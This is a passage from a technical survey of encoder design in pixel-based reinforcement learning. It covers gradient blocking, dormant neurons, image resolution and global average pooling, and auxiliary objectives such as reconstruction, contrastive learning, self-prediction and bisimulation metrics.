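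Yarats and colleagues argue that the encoder loses nothing essential when the actor's gradient is blocked. The ideal SAC policy is proportional to $\exp(Q(h,a)/\alpha)$, so a critic that rates every action correctly already contains all the information the actor needs. That argument is weakest at the start of training. Cetin and colleagues found that a self-overfitted critic becomes much less sensitive to the action, and such a critic gives the encoder little information about which action to take. Blocking the gradient also slows the encoder's learning, which SAC-AE compensates for by updating the slow copy of the encoder faster than the rest of the slow critic.

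*MATE* (2026), a method for agents with memory, still blocks the actor's gradient from the encoder for the same reason. Other designs do the reverse. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that training collapsed when the actor and critic both updated a shared transformer, and that blocking the critic's gradient fixed it. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) also trains its encoder only through the actor. In *Echo* (2026), the critic uses the simulator's state vector and only the actor uses the image encoder, so the actor's gradient can train the encoder without disturbing the critic. In all these designs, only one of the two losses, the actor's or the critic's, trains the encoder.

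### What actors and critics keep

The choice of loss matters because actors and critics need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. Two situations can have the same value but require opposite actions, so a representation that is perfect for the critic can be useless for the actor.

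They tested this on all the Procgen games in the easy mode, which has 200 training levels. They trained PPO and two related algorithms, once with a shared encoder and once with separate ones, and estimated how much information each representation held about four quantities. For PPO, separate encoders changed the amounts as follows, compared with the shared encoder:

| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
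|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led to the next observation | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two representations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

An actor whose representation encodes which level it is in risks doing worse on new levels. If $I$ is the information that the representation contains about the level, $n$ is the number of training levels and $D$ bounds the range of possible values, the gap between returns on training levels and on all levels is at most $\sqrt{2D^2I/n}$. With $n=200$ and $I=2$, the bound is about 14% of $D$.

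PPO with separate encoders for the actor and critic outperformed a version with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. The training schedule might explain some of it. The shared network trained for three passes over each batch, while the separate actor trained for one and the separate critic for nine.

In the table, the actor's encoder held 37% more information about value, although nothing trained it to predict value. Garcin and colleagues found that the observations had become more informative about value, while the actor's encoder still extracted about 90% of that information. The critic influences which observations the actor's encoder receives, even when the two networks share no weights, because it affects the actor's updates and therefore the data the agent collects.

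If the same held for SAC-AE, training the encoder only through the critic would favour information about value over information about actions. The study doesn't show whether it does, because all three of its algorithms learn on-policy, from fresh data. There is also reason to expect a smaller effect in SAC, because its critic must distinguish between actions, while the PPO critic estimates the value of a state.

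### Networks that stop learning

Wrong targets can do damage that outlasts them. Plasticity loss is the gradual decline of a network's ability to learn from new data. According to *AltNet* (2025), nobody has identified its precise cause, but one symptom is easy to measure. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons a score:

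$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb E_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_{k}\mathbb E_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$. The neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If $\tau=0.025$ and the average output across the layer is 0.4, a neuron that averages 0.004 has a score of 0.01 and is dormant. With the common ReLU activation, a neuron that always outputs zero also passes back a zero gradient, so its weights stop changing.

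Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons accumulate as DQN trains on Atari games and rarely recover. To find out why, they trained a network to classify photographs. The number of dormant neurons fell over time when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time they reshuffled the labels. They then trained an Atari agent on a fixed dataset, and dormant neurons still accumulated. The number fell only when they also fixed the targets. Moving targets therefore seem to matter more than changing data, at least for dormant neurons. However, reshuffling labels changes the targets more abruptly than a critic's drift does, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is less of a problem when the task changes gradually.

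Ma and colleagues argue that visual control agents are held back mainly by damage in the critic's own layers rather than by a poor representation. When they switched off augmentation in DrQ-v2, the fraction of active neurons fell in the critic but changed little in the encoder or the actor. Restoring the critic's plasticity partway through a run without augmentation improved performance markedly. They also replaced the encoder with a frozen network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the agent still did much better with augmentation than without.

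This seems to contradict Cetin and colleagues, whose agent recovered almost completely once they froze a good encoder. But their encoder had learned on the cheetah task itself, while the other had learned from photographs, none of which show the task's cheetah. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that counting active neurons has limitations in convolutional networks, which is where the encoder's damage would be. Both groups attribute the trouble to a critic that trains on bad targets early on. Ma and colleagues found that augmentation could not rescue an agent that had trained too long without it, and that switching it off late did no harm.

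Extra updates on the same data can lower performance. On quadruped run, a task with a four-legged body, DrQ-v2 scored 579 with one update per two environment steps and 417 with four times as many updates. It scored 784 when it started at the low rate and switched to the high one after the critic had recovered. Each score is an average over five runs, with a wide spread.

Newer work suggests that dormant neurons are better at indicating a training problem than explaining it. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a modern network with normalisation layers on three image-based tasks with a simulated dog. Resetting dormant neurons did not restore the network's ability to learn, because the size of a neuron's outputs does not reliably show whether it receives useful gradients. They recommend measuring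 the gradients instead. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three control tasks and confirmed that plasticity loss is most pronounced early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, though, the main cause of failure was instability in the critic's bootstrapped learning.

### When the reward is enough

An encoder doesn't always need another objective. Li and colleagues took agents that already used augmentation and added a range of self-supervised losses, which create training targets from the images or transitions themselves. With the same data and augmentation, no loss brought a meaningful improvement overall, and neither did combinations found by automated search. Results varied between environments, and no method was best in all of them.

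Cetin and colleagues went further and removed augmentation as well. Their method, A-LIX, replaces each value in a feature map with a random weighted average of its neighbours, which smooths the gradient during backpropagation. The encoder still learns only from the reward. A-LIX outperformed DrQ-v2 across 15 control tasks. On Atari 100K its mean human-normalised score was 0.753, against 0.704 for SPR, which uses both augmentation and an auxiliary objective, although SPR's median was marginally higher (0.415 against 0.411). So a signal as weak as the reward can train a good encoder if something stops the encoder from fitting the noise.

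It also helps if the reward is informative from the first step and the image shows little besides the task. The task in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) met both conditions. The agent rotates a crystal until it lines up with an X-ray beam, and it sees only an 84-by-84-pixel image of the spots made by the scattered X-rays. With no auxiliary objective, it reached a 100% success rate in simulation within 200,000 to 300,000 training steps. It then aligned real crystals with only one or two more moves on average.

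The reward at step $t$ was

$$R_t=\frac{100\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)}{d_0\sqrt t}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle to the nearest target, with a bonus of 100 for arriving within 50 steps. If the crystal starts 40 degrees away and the first move brings it 10 degrees closer, the agent earns 25 at once. Nothing in the image moves unless the agent acts, and episodes are short, so little of the value depends on distant guesses. The agent also used random shifts, three-step returns and an algorithm that perturbs its weights according to how many neurons are dormant.

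The simulator could compute this reward only because it knew the crystal's true orientation. Each reward was in effect a label for the one state variable that mattered, so the training signal was much closer to that of supervised learning than the signal most agents receive.

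## Image resolution and encoder design

Agents usually train on heavily shrunken images, and an encoder can extract only the detail that remains. The standard image sizes come from early experiments, in which researchers chose them for convenience.

### Where 84×84 and 64×64 came from

The 84-by-84 image began with DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, converted each Atari frame to greyscale and shrank it from 210 by 160 pixels to 110 by 84 to save computation. They then cropped it to a square only because their GPU code for convolutions required square inputs. *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead halved the frames to 104 by 80, which gave crisp images with little computation. By then 84 by 84 was the standard, and researchers had carried it over to the DeepMind Control Suite.

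*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) used 64-by-64 images for an early world model. Cobbe and colleagues chose the same size for Procgen and, according to Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), gave no reason. Both 64 by 64 and 84 by 84 are still in use. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 64 by 64 for Procgen and 84 by 84 for Atari, while *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) uses 64 by 64 for 26 Atari games.

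Shrinking an image can remove details the agent needs. In the Atari game Venture, the player is a small bright dot, and the usual interpolation smooths it away. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by first keeping the brightest value in each two-by-two square of pixels. In Procgen's Bigfish, the direction the player's fish is facing is hard to see at low resolution. If two states look the same after shrinking, the task is no longer a block MDP, and no encoder can tell them apart from that image, however good its training signal.

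### From feature maps to a vector

Espeholt and colleagues introduced the Impala encoder in 2018, and it has become the usual choice for Procgen and for larger Atari agents. It has 15 convolutional layers in three blocks. Each block starts with a convolution, which slides filters of three by three pixels over the image. Max pooling then halves the height and width by keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood. Four more convolutions follow in two pairs, and the network adds each pair's input to its output.

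A 64-by-64 image shrinks to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8. In the double-width version, the last block produces 64 channels, each an 8-by-8 feature map showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

The network now has to turn these 64 grids into a single vector. Impala flattens them, which means that it lists all 4,096 numbers in a row. A dense layer, in which every input has its own weight to every output, then maps them to a representation with 256 entries. Leaving out the 256 bias terms, that takes

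$$8\times8\times64\times256=1{,}048{,}576$$

weights. With a 112-by-112 image, the final grids are 14 by 14, and the count rises to

$$14\times14\times64\times256=3{,}211{,}264.$$

The convolutional layers don't grow, because the same filters slide over a larger image. The dense layer's share of the network therefore rises from 73% to 89%.

Global average pooling replaces each feature map $F^c$, of height $H$ and width $W$, with its mean:

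$$g^c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}F^c_{ij}$$

The dense layer then receives 64 numbers and needs $64\times256=16{,}384$ weights at either resolution. It also has less to learn than it would after flattening, when it has a separate weight for each pattern in each place. With those separate weights, what the layer learns about an enemy in the top left doesn't carry over to the bottom right.

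Standard image classifiers have long used global average pooling. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) added it to Impala, partly because of a programming mistake, and called the result Impoola. They had been trying to prune a whole network, but the mistake removed most of the weights from the dense layer alone, and the agent still performed well. On unseen Procgen levels, their largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than their largest Impala network, with 35% fewer parameters.

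### Why wider networks do worse on Atari

Larger networks usually perform better in supervised learning, but often perform worse in pixel-based reinforcement learning. Sokar and Castro (2025) traced much of this problem to the step between the convolutional and dense layers in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with the Impala encoder on 20 Atari games, for 200 million steps with five random seeds. The dense layer had 512 units, and they also tested layers two, four and eight times as wide.

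Making every layer four times as wide lowered scores. Dormant neurons, which output almost nothing, were common in the dense layers at the end of training but rare in the convolutional ones. Widening only the first dense layer, until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one, lowered scores by almost the same amount. Enlarging the connection between the convolutional layers and the first dense layer is therefore enough to cause almost all of the drop, though the experiment doesn't show how wider convolutional layers would perform if that connection stayed the same size.

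Sokar and Castro's pruning results fit this explanation. Other researchers had restored the performance of wide networks by removing most of the weights. Sokar and Castro removed 90% of them and got higher scores when they pruned only the dense part than when they pruned the whole network.

Global average pooling raised scores at every width tested. It also helped on the full set of 60 games, on Atari 100K and when the agent made more updates per environment step. Adding a dense layer hurt the flattened network, but the pooled network still performed well. After 100 million steps, pooling outperformed pruning, weight decay, layer normalisation and the more complicated soft mixture of experts (SoftMoE).

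SoftMoE splits the feature maps into tokens, one for each grid position, and applies the same weights to all of them. In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024), a single expert performed about as well as several, so most of the benefit came from using tokens. With either pooling or tokens, the dense layer no longer needs separate weights for every position.

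The evidence from dormant neurons is weaker. In Trumpp and colleagues' 2026 experiments with PPO on Procgen, dormant neurons were concentrated in the early convolutional layers of the flattened network, and the dense layer had about the same fraction of them with and without pooling. The two studies used different agents and games, so both observations may be right, but if they are, dormancy in the dense layer can't be the general explanation. The drop in scores when only one connection grows is more direct evidence.

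Other changes to the encoder can have large effects. *Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) multiplied the outputs of parallel layers and max-pooled the products. With no change to the hyperparameters, this improved the performance of PQN, a simplified relative of DQN, by 80% across 57 Atari games and took it well past Rainbow. An improvement of that size could easily hide the difference between two learning algorithms tested with different encoders.

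### Procgen at five resolutions

Trumpp and colleagues built Procgen-HD to vary image size alone. It has the same 16 games as Procgen, with the same levels and rewards, but can draw the games at any resolution. Larger images show the agent the same part of the game in more detail. They trained PPO with the Impala and Impoola encoders at 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112 pixels per side, using three network widths and five seeds. The main experiment used Procgen's standard easy mode.

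Impoola's test score rose with resolution at every width. Its best score was 0.674, at 112 by 112. Impala's score rose slightly up to 80 by 80, where it peaked at 0.527, and then declined. Trumpp and colleagues attribute the 28% gain between these two best scores to visual scaling.

That figure combines several changes. Impoola's best score was about 18% above its score at 64 by 64 pixels with half the width, which puts the smaller network at roughly 0.57. That smaller network already scored about 8% higher than the best Impala network. The 18% gain comes from higher resolution and doubled width together, so resolution alone probably explains less than that.

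The gains were largest in Dodgeball and Starpilot, where the agent has to track small moving objects, and in Maze and Heist, where seeing distant walls and keys clearly probably helps. They were small in Coinrun, Chaser and Jumper, because 64 by 64 pixels already show the main obstacles in those games. This pattern supports the idea that sharper images help by restoring missing information. In a separate test on hard Starpilot levels, Impoola kept improving as the resolution rose to 224 by 224 pixels.

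On the hard levels, both encoders, including Impala, scored higher at 96 by 96 pixels than at 64 by 64. Flattening therefore makes extra detail harder, but not impossible, to use. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that the easy setting leaves too little room for improvement, since agents already score about 0.9 on its training levels.

They also tested why Impala struggles. The two possible causes were the reach of its filters and the size of its dense layer. The filters reach far enough, because each position in the final grid can draw on a window 141 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image even at 112 by 112. The variants below all use triple-width networks and 96-by-96 images, and the weight counts follow from their grid sizes.

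| Encoder | Weights into the dense layer | Test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Impala | 3,538,944 | Baseline |
| Larger filters, 5 by 5 | 3,538,944 | No benefit |
| More shrinking in the first block | 1,572,864 | Modest gain |
| Representation of 50 entries instead of 256 | 691,200 | Larger gain |
| A fourth convolutional block | 884,736 | Best of the four changes to Impala |
| Impoola | 24,576 | Highest overall |

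Every change that shrank the dense layer helped, while larger filters alone did not. Performance didn't track the layer's size exactly. Adding a fourth block worked better than the 50-entry representation despite leaving more weights, but it also made the network deeper.

Increasing the image resolution from 64 by 64 to 112 by 112 made training take about 2.7 times as long. Pooling doesn't reduce this slowdown, because nearly all the computation happens in the convolutional layers.

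### What pooling discards

If one cell of a 64-cell feature map has the value 6.4 and the rest are 0, the map's average is 0.1 wherever that cell is. Averaging therefore seems to discard position, which an agent surely needs if it has to dodge objects.

In practice, the convolutional layers can encode position before the averaging. Convolutions usually pad the edge of the image with zeros, and filters near the edge respond to that padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that networks use this response to encode position, and that networks without padding do not encode it. In later layers, some channels can then respond to patterns on the left and others to patterns on the right. The average of a "left" channel still shows that something is on the left.

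The same group tested this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021). They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell after global average pooling. It was right 100% of the time, even with 49 cells. When they randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy on the 49 cells fell to 21.4%. The network had therefore used the pattern of active channels to encode position. It learned to do this with position as the label, and a network trained on reward may not learn to do so as reliably.

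In many games, objects' positions relative to one another also matter more than their positions on the screen. Since each final grid cell can use information from the whole image, a channel could detect "enemy just ahead of the player" before pooling, and the average would preserve that signal.

Pooling should reduce performance most when screen position matters directly. In Coinrun and Ninja, the camera follows the player, so an obstacle's place on the screen is also its place relative to the player. In Trumpp and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Impala did better on these two games, especially early in training, but its advantage faded on the hard levels. A compromise that averaged each feature map down to a two-by-two grid matched Impala on the games with a moving camera. On the other games, it beat Impala but did worse than full pooling.

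Ignoring screen position may even help an agent on new levels. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the characters in Bigfish against a fixed background, Impala's action probabilities changed a lot and Impoola's changed much less. An agent that ignores position is more likely to apply what it learned about a fish in one place when a new level puts the fish elsewhere.

### How short the representation can be

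Pooling shrinks the input to the dense layer. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, shrank its output instead. They took the encoder's vector $z$, with $D$ entries, and multiplied it by a fixed random matrix:

$$h=B^\top z,\qquad B\in\mathbb R^{D\times k},\qquad B^\top B=I_k$$

The value and policy networks receive only the $k$ numbers in $h$. The condition $B^\top B=I_k$ means that the columns of $B$ are perpendicular and have length one, so the projection doesn't stretch some directions more than others. Training updates the encoder but not $B$.

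They proved that this loses nothing the value function needs if two conditions hold. The optimal values must be a linear function of some set of features, $V^*(s)=\Theta^*\phi(s)$, and $k$ must be at least the rank of $\Theta^*$, the number of independent directions it uses. The second condition is easy to meet because the rank can't exceed the number of outputs, so a network that estimates the values of six actions never needs more than six dimensions. The first condition is much stronger, since it assumes the encoder can find features that make the problem linear.

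The experiments suggest that very short representations often suffice. Two dimensions were enough for simple control tasks with state vectors, and one to three were enough for MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. On five full Atari games, the encoder's output had 512 entries, but performance matched the unrestricted agent once the representation's length $k$ passed a small threshold that varied by game. On Phoenix, a trainable projection sometimes collapsed at larger values of $k$, while a fixed one remained reliable.

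The flattened layer could still be harmful despite these results. The Atari encoder still produced its 512 numbers before the projection, so the method limits what the later networks receive but doesn't remove the large layer. The results do suggest that a 256-entry representation is far larger than many tasks need, which is consistent with the gain Impala got from a 50-entry one.

### How resolution affects comparisons

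A benchmark's resolution can affect which encoder looks better. On the easy Procgen levels, Impoola's lead over Impala grows with image size, so a comparison only at 64 by 64 understates the lead at larger sizes. In Ninja, where Impala has an early advantage, the trend in the 2026 results suggests that Impoola overtakes it as resolution rises.

The choice of encoder also affects what researchers conclude about resolution. If they tested only Impala on the easy levels, they would conclude that images larger than 80 by 80 are useless, whereas testing only Impoola would suggest that larger images help. Trumpp and colleagues therefore argue that the standard sizes favour designs such as Impala, whose weaknesses show mainly on larger images.

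The evidence is less direct for the ranking of whole methods. Trumpp and colleagues used only PPO on Procgen-HD, which has two-dimensional game worlds and a small set of discrete actions, so it is unclear whether their results extend to continuous control or to agents with a replay buffer. They also compared encoders, not auxiliary objectives. A fair test of two auxiliary objectives should at least use the same encoder and image size for both, and repeating it at a second resolution would show whether the result depends on resolution.

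## Auxiliary objectives and what each makes the encoder keep

Since the critic's loss gives the encoder so little to learn from, designers often add a second loss:

$$L=L_{\text{critic}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the auxiliary objective shapes the encoder. Each objective makes the encoder keep some details of the image and lets it discard others. Echchahed and Castro point out that too much information in the representation slows learning, while too little prevents the agent from learning the best policy.

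A toy example shows how the objectives differ. Each image has 1,000 pixels. Ten of them form a ring that shows a robot with one rotating joint, and the one lit pixel in the ring marks the joint's angle. The other 990 show a film of a street. The joint has a velocity of −1, 0 or +1 pixels per step. At each step, the agent's action, also −1, 0 or +1, changes the velocity by that amount, but the velocity stays between −1 and +1. The joint then moves. The reward is 1 when the joint points at pixel 6 and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the last two frames, so it can work out the velocity. Ten angles and three velocities make 30 robot states, and a good encoder distinguishes them and discards the film.

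### Reconstruction

Reconstruction adds a decoder $D$, a second network that redraws the image from the representation:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert D(f(x))-x\rVert^2$$

The encoder has to keep whatever changes many pixels by a large amount, but it can drop whatever changes only a few. In the toy image, each robot pixel is lit a tenth of the time, so its variance is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. Suppose the film's pixels vary just as much. A decoder with no information does best by drawing the average picture, which gives a squared error per frame of $1{,}000\times0.09=90$. The robot accounts for 0.9 of this and the film for 89.1, so storing the joint's angle perfectly lowers the loss by only 1%.

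Film pixels also tend to change together, so a few numbers can describe much of their variation. If the overall brightness of the street accounts for a tenth of the film's variation, storing that single number lowers the loss by 8.9, about ten times as much as storing the angle does. A short representation therefore fills up with information about the film, leaving no room for the robot. A longer one may hold both, but the critic still has to learn which parts of it describe the robot.

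So reconstruction depends on how much of the image's variation comes from the parts that matter for the task. In images of a cheetah on a plain backdrop, much of it does, because little else moves. Reconstruction helped Yarats and colleagues on that task in 2019. They first trained a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the representation, separately from the policy. The agent did better the more often they updated the autoencoder. When they also let the actor and critic train the encoder, learning became unstable, partly because of the noise, so they switched to an autoencoder without the noise.

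DreamerV3, which learns a world model and practises inside it, also uses reconstruction. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested it on five tasks in which the important object is tiny. They shrank the ball in a ball-and-cup task to a twelfth of its size, narrowed cartpole's pole to a twentieth of its width, and changed three other tasks in a similar way. Their own agent, which keeps Dreamer's design but has no decoder, did far better than DreamerV3 on these tasks. Reconstruction can therefore lose a small object even when the background is still, as it was here.

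### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning doesn't redraw anything. The encoder only has to recognise an image among others. In CURL, which Laskin and colleagues published in 2020, each image in a batch appears as two randomly shifted copies, as *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes. The encoder turns one copy into a vector $q$, and a slow copy of the encoder turns the other into $k_+$. The remaining images in the batch supply the wrong answers. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

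$$L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_+))}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k_j))}$$

where sim is a learned similarity score and the sum runs over the whole batch. The loss falls when $q$ resembles its partner more than it resembles anything else.

In the toy example, a batch of 512 images contains about 17 for each robot state. An encoder that keeps only the robot can narrow the search to the 17 or so images with the same state, so its loss can't fall below about $\ln 17\approx2.8$, compared with $\ln512\approx6.2$ for guessing. An encoder that keeps only the film can identify nearly every image, since two images rarely share a frame. Its loss is already close to zero, so also keeping the robot would barely reduce it.

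Contrastive learning makes the encoder keep details that still distinguish images after they are shifted. The number of pixels a detail covers matters less than it does for reconstruction. The method therefore assumes that whatever distinguishes two images also matters for acting, which is reasonable when the robot is the only thing that moves.

### Predicting the reward or the action

Two simple objectives do get rid of the film. The first is reward prediction, in which a small network $R$ predicts the reward from the representation and the action:

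$$L_{\text{rew}}=\mathbb E\big[(R(f(x_t),a_t)-r_t)^2\big]$$

The street has no effect on the reward, so the encoder can drop it, but it can also drop almost everything else. In the toy task, it only needs to keep one bit, which records whether the joint points at pixel 6. The velocity is lost, because all three velocities earn the same reward when the joint is at pixel 6. The agent needs the velocity to choose its action, since a joint resting at pixel 6 needs no push, while one passing through needs a push against its motion.

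The cheetah has the same problem because its reward depends only on forward speed. An encoder could predict that reward well from little more than the speed and lose the angles and velocities of the leg joints. Predicting the immediate reward is enough only if situations with the same immediate reward also require the same action. Predicting the rewards of several future steps for a given sequence of actions would make the encoder keep the joint's velocity, because a moving joint soon leaves pixel 6.

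Inverse dynamics has nearly the opposite weakness. A network $I$ sees two successive representations and has to name the action between them:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert I(f(x_t),f(x_{t+1}))-a_t\rVert^2$$

This form is for continuous actions. For discrete actions, Li and colleagues use the usual classification loss. The film contains no information about the action, so the encoder can again drop the film. In the toy example, though, the action appears as a change in velocity. An encoder that keeps only the velocity therefore recovers the action as well as any encoder could, but loses the direction in which the joint is pointing.

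The objective therefore works only if everything relevant is under the agent's immediate control. A traffic light matters to a driver, but the driver's actions don't change it. Letting more time pass between the two observations solves the toy problem but wouldn't help with the traffic light. In the toy problem, the longer gap lets the first action affect how far the joint has travelled, so the angle becomes useful.

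### Self-prediction and the constant solution

An encoder can also learn by predicting its own next output. A transition network $g$ takes the current representation and the action, and its target is the representation of the next image:

$$L_{\text{self}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert g(f(x_t),a_t)-f(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Self-prediction doesn't reconstruct the image, so details that fill more pixels don't automatically count for more in the loss. However, the encoder produces both the input to $g$ and the target. If it maps every image to the same vector $c$, and $g$ always outputs $c$, the loss is exactly zero in any environment. This is complete representation collapse. The critic's bootstrapped target also depends on the network's own output, but it includes a real reward, whereas the self-prediction target comes entirely from the encoder.

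Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bridging State and History Representations* why the stop-gradient, a common remedy, works. With a stop-gradient, the agent treats the target $f(x_{t+1})$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The target can come from the current encoder or from a slowly updated copy of it.

A case with one number shows the mechanism. Let the representation be $h=ws$, where $s$ is some feature of the image with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the next value of the feature be $s'=0.9s$ plus noise that keeps its variance at 1. The predictor multiplies $h$ by $g$. The expected loss is

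$$w^2(g^2-1.8g+1)$$

and the best predictor, $g=0.9$, brings it down to $0.19w^2$. If the gradient flows through both the prediction and the target, its value with respect to $w$ is $0.38w$. Every update then shrinks $w$ towards zero, because shrinking everything is the easiest way to shrink an error that noise makes unavoidable. With a stop-gradient, only the prediction counts, and the gradient is

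$$2wg(g-0.9)$$

This is zero when $g=0.9$, so $w$ stays where it is.

Ni and colleagues proved the general version for a linear encoder with weight matrix $W$ and a linear predictor. If the predictor is always optimal, the steps are infinitesimally small and no other loss trains the encoder, then $W^\top W$ keeps its initial value throughout training, so directions that start out independent stay independent. The constant solution still has zero loss, but training no longer leads to it. Avoiding collapse does not guarantee that the encoder learns anything useful.

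The experiments mostly agree with the theory, although the networks were not linear, and none of the tests used camera images. On four simulated bodies, with state vectors as input, the encoder started with 50 independent dimensions. Without the stop-gradient, both that number and returns fell sharply, and the collapse was worse for bodies with longer state vectors. On 20 small grid worlds with rare rewards, the slow copy preserved the number of dimensions, while the current encoder lost some even with a stop-gradient, a difference the theory doesn't predict.

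An encoder that avoids collapse may or may not keep the film. If the street scene plays in order, the next frame is largely predictable from the current one, so keeping the film adds little prediction error. If the frames are shuffled, keeping them causes errors that no predictor can remove. The distractors in Ni and colleagues' experiments were also unpredictable, since they were new random numbers at every step. This may partly explain why self-prediction coped with them better than predicting the observation did.

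Self-prediction therefore allows the encoder to drop the film but doesn't always make it do so. It needs another loss to determine what the encoder must keep. Reward prediction is one candidate and complements self-prediction well. To predict the reward, the encoder has to keep whether the joint is at pixel 6. To predict whether the joint will be there at the next step, it needs the angle and the velocity. Predicting rewards over many steps requires the encoder to distinguish all 30 robot states.

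A separate reward predictor may even be unnecessary. Ni and colleagues showed that if the critic's values are exactly right and the representation predicts its own next distribution, the expected reward follows from the two:

$$R(h,a)=Q(h,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\big]$$

Early in training the values are far from right, so in practice the guarantee arrives late.

Several agents from 2026 drop Dreamer's decoder and predict representations instead. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game with a large two-dimensional world, where earlier agents without reconstruction, some of which predicted actions instead, had done worse. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports gains on navigation tasks that require long memory and results on the DeepMind Control Suite that match strong agents. Based on ablations, it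 attributes the gains to predicting the next embedding with a transformer.

Morihira and colleagues rule out the constant solution in the loss itself. They compute the correlation matrix $C$ between the features of the image embedding and those predicted from the world model's state, and minimise

$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first term of the loss pushes each predicted feature to correlate with its counterpart. A constant feature can't correlate with anything, so it scores badly. The second term discourages different features from carrying the same information. Morihira and colleagues' agent was competitive with DreamerV3 across 20 standard control tasks, and a million steps took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours for their own version of Dreamer. But nothing in the loss singles out the robot, and they leave moving backgrounds to future work.

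Keeping more information can make an encoder's representations harder to predict. In *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025), a world model trained only to preserve information about Pong produced representations without clear structure, which made the next representation harder to predict. It is also difficult to isolate the effect of the loss. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares reconstruction with two objectives that don't use a decoder, but cautions that the extra predictors and the scales of the losses also differ, so the comparison is between whole strategies rather than the losses alone.

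### Bisimulation metrics

Self-prediction leaves the encoder free to keep a predictable film. A bisimulation metric doesn't, because it prescribes how far apart two representations should be. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close:

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big)$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of possible next states, the average distance that remains after pairing them up as favourably as possible. If each action has only one outcome, it is simply the distance between the two next states. The encoder learns by matching a distance $\delta$ between representations to this target:

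$$L_{\text{bis}}=\mathbb E\big[(\delta(f(x),f(x'))-d(x,x'))^2\big]$$

In the toy example, two images with the same angle and velocity but different street scenes have distance 0, now and at every later step, so the loss pulls their representations together. A joint at rest on pixel 6 and one at rest on pixel 5 differ in reward by 1 at every step while the agent leaves them alone. With $\gamma=0.9$, their distance is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. A joint at rest on pixel 6 and one passing through it earn the same reward at first, but one step later only the resting joint is still on target. Their distance is therefore at least 0.9, and the encoder keeps the velocity.

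The optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, so the encoder can safely merge states at distance zero. The method relies on rewards that vary. Until the agent first reaches pixel 6, every reward it has seen is 0, so every target distance built from that experience can also be 0, and a constant encoder would then fit them perfectly.

Practical versions simplify the target. *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) compares three of them. DBC replaces the maximum over actions with the current policy's actions, so the encoder may merge states that differ only under actions the policy doesn't take. MICo draws the two next states independently instead of pairing them up, which is easier to compute but can give a state a positive distance from itself. SimSR also draws the next states independently, and measures $\delta$ by the angle between representations, partly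 to prevent collapse.

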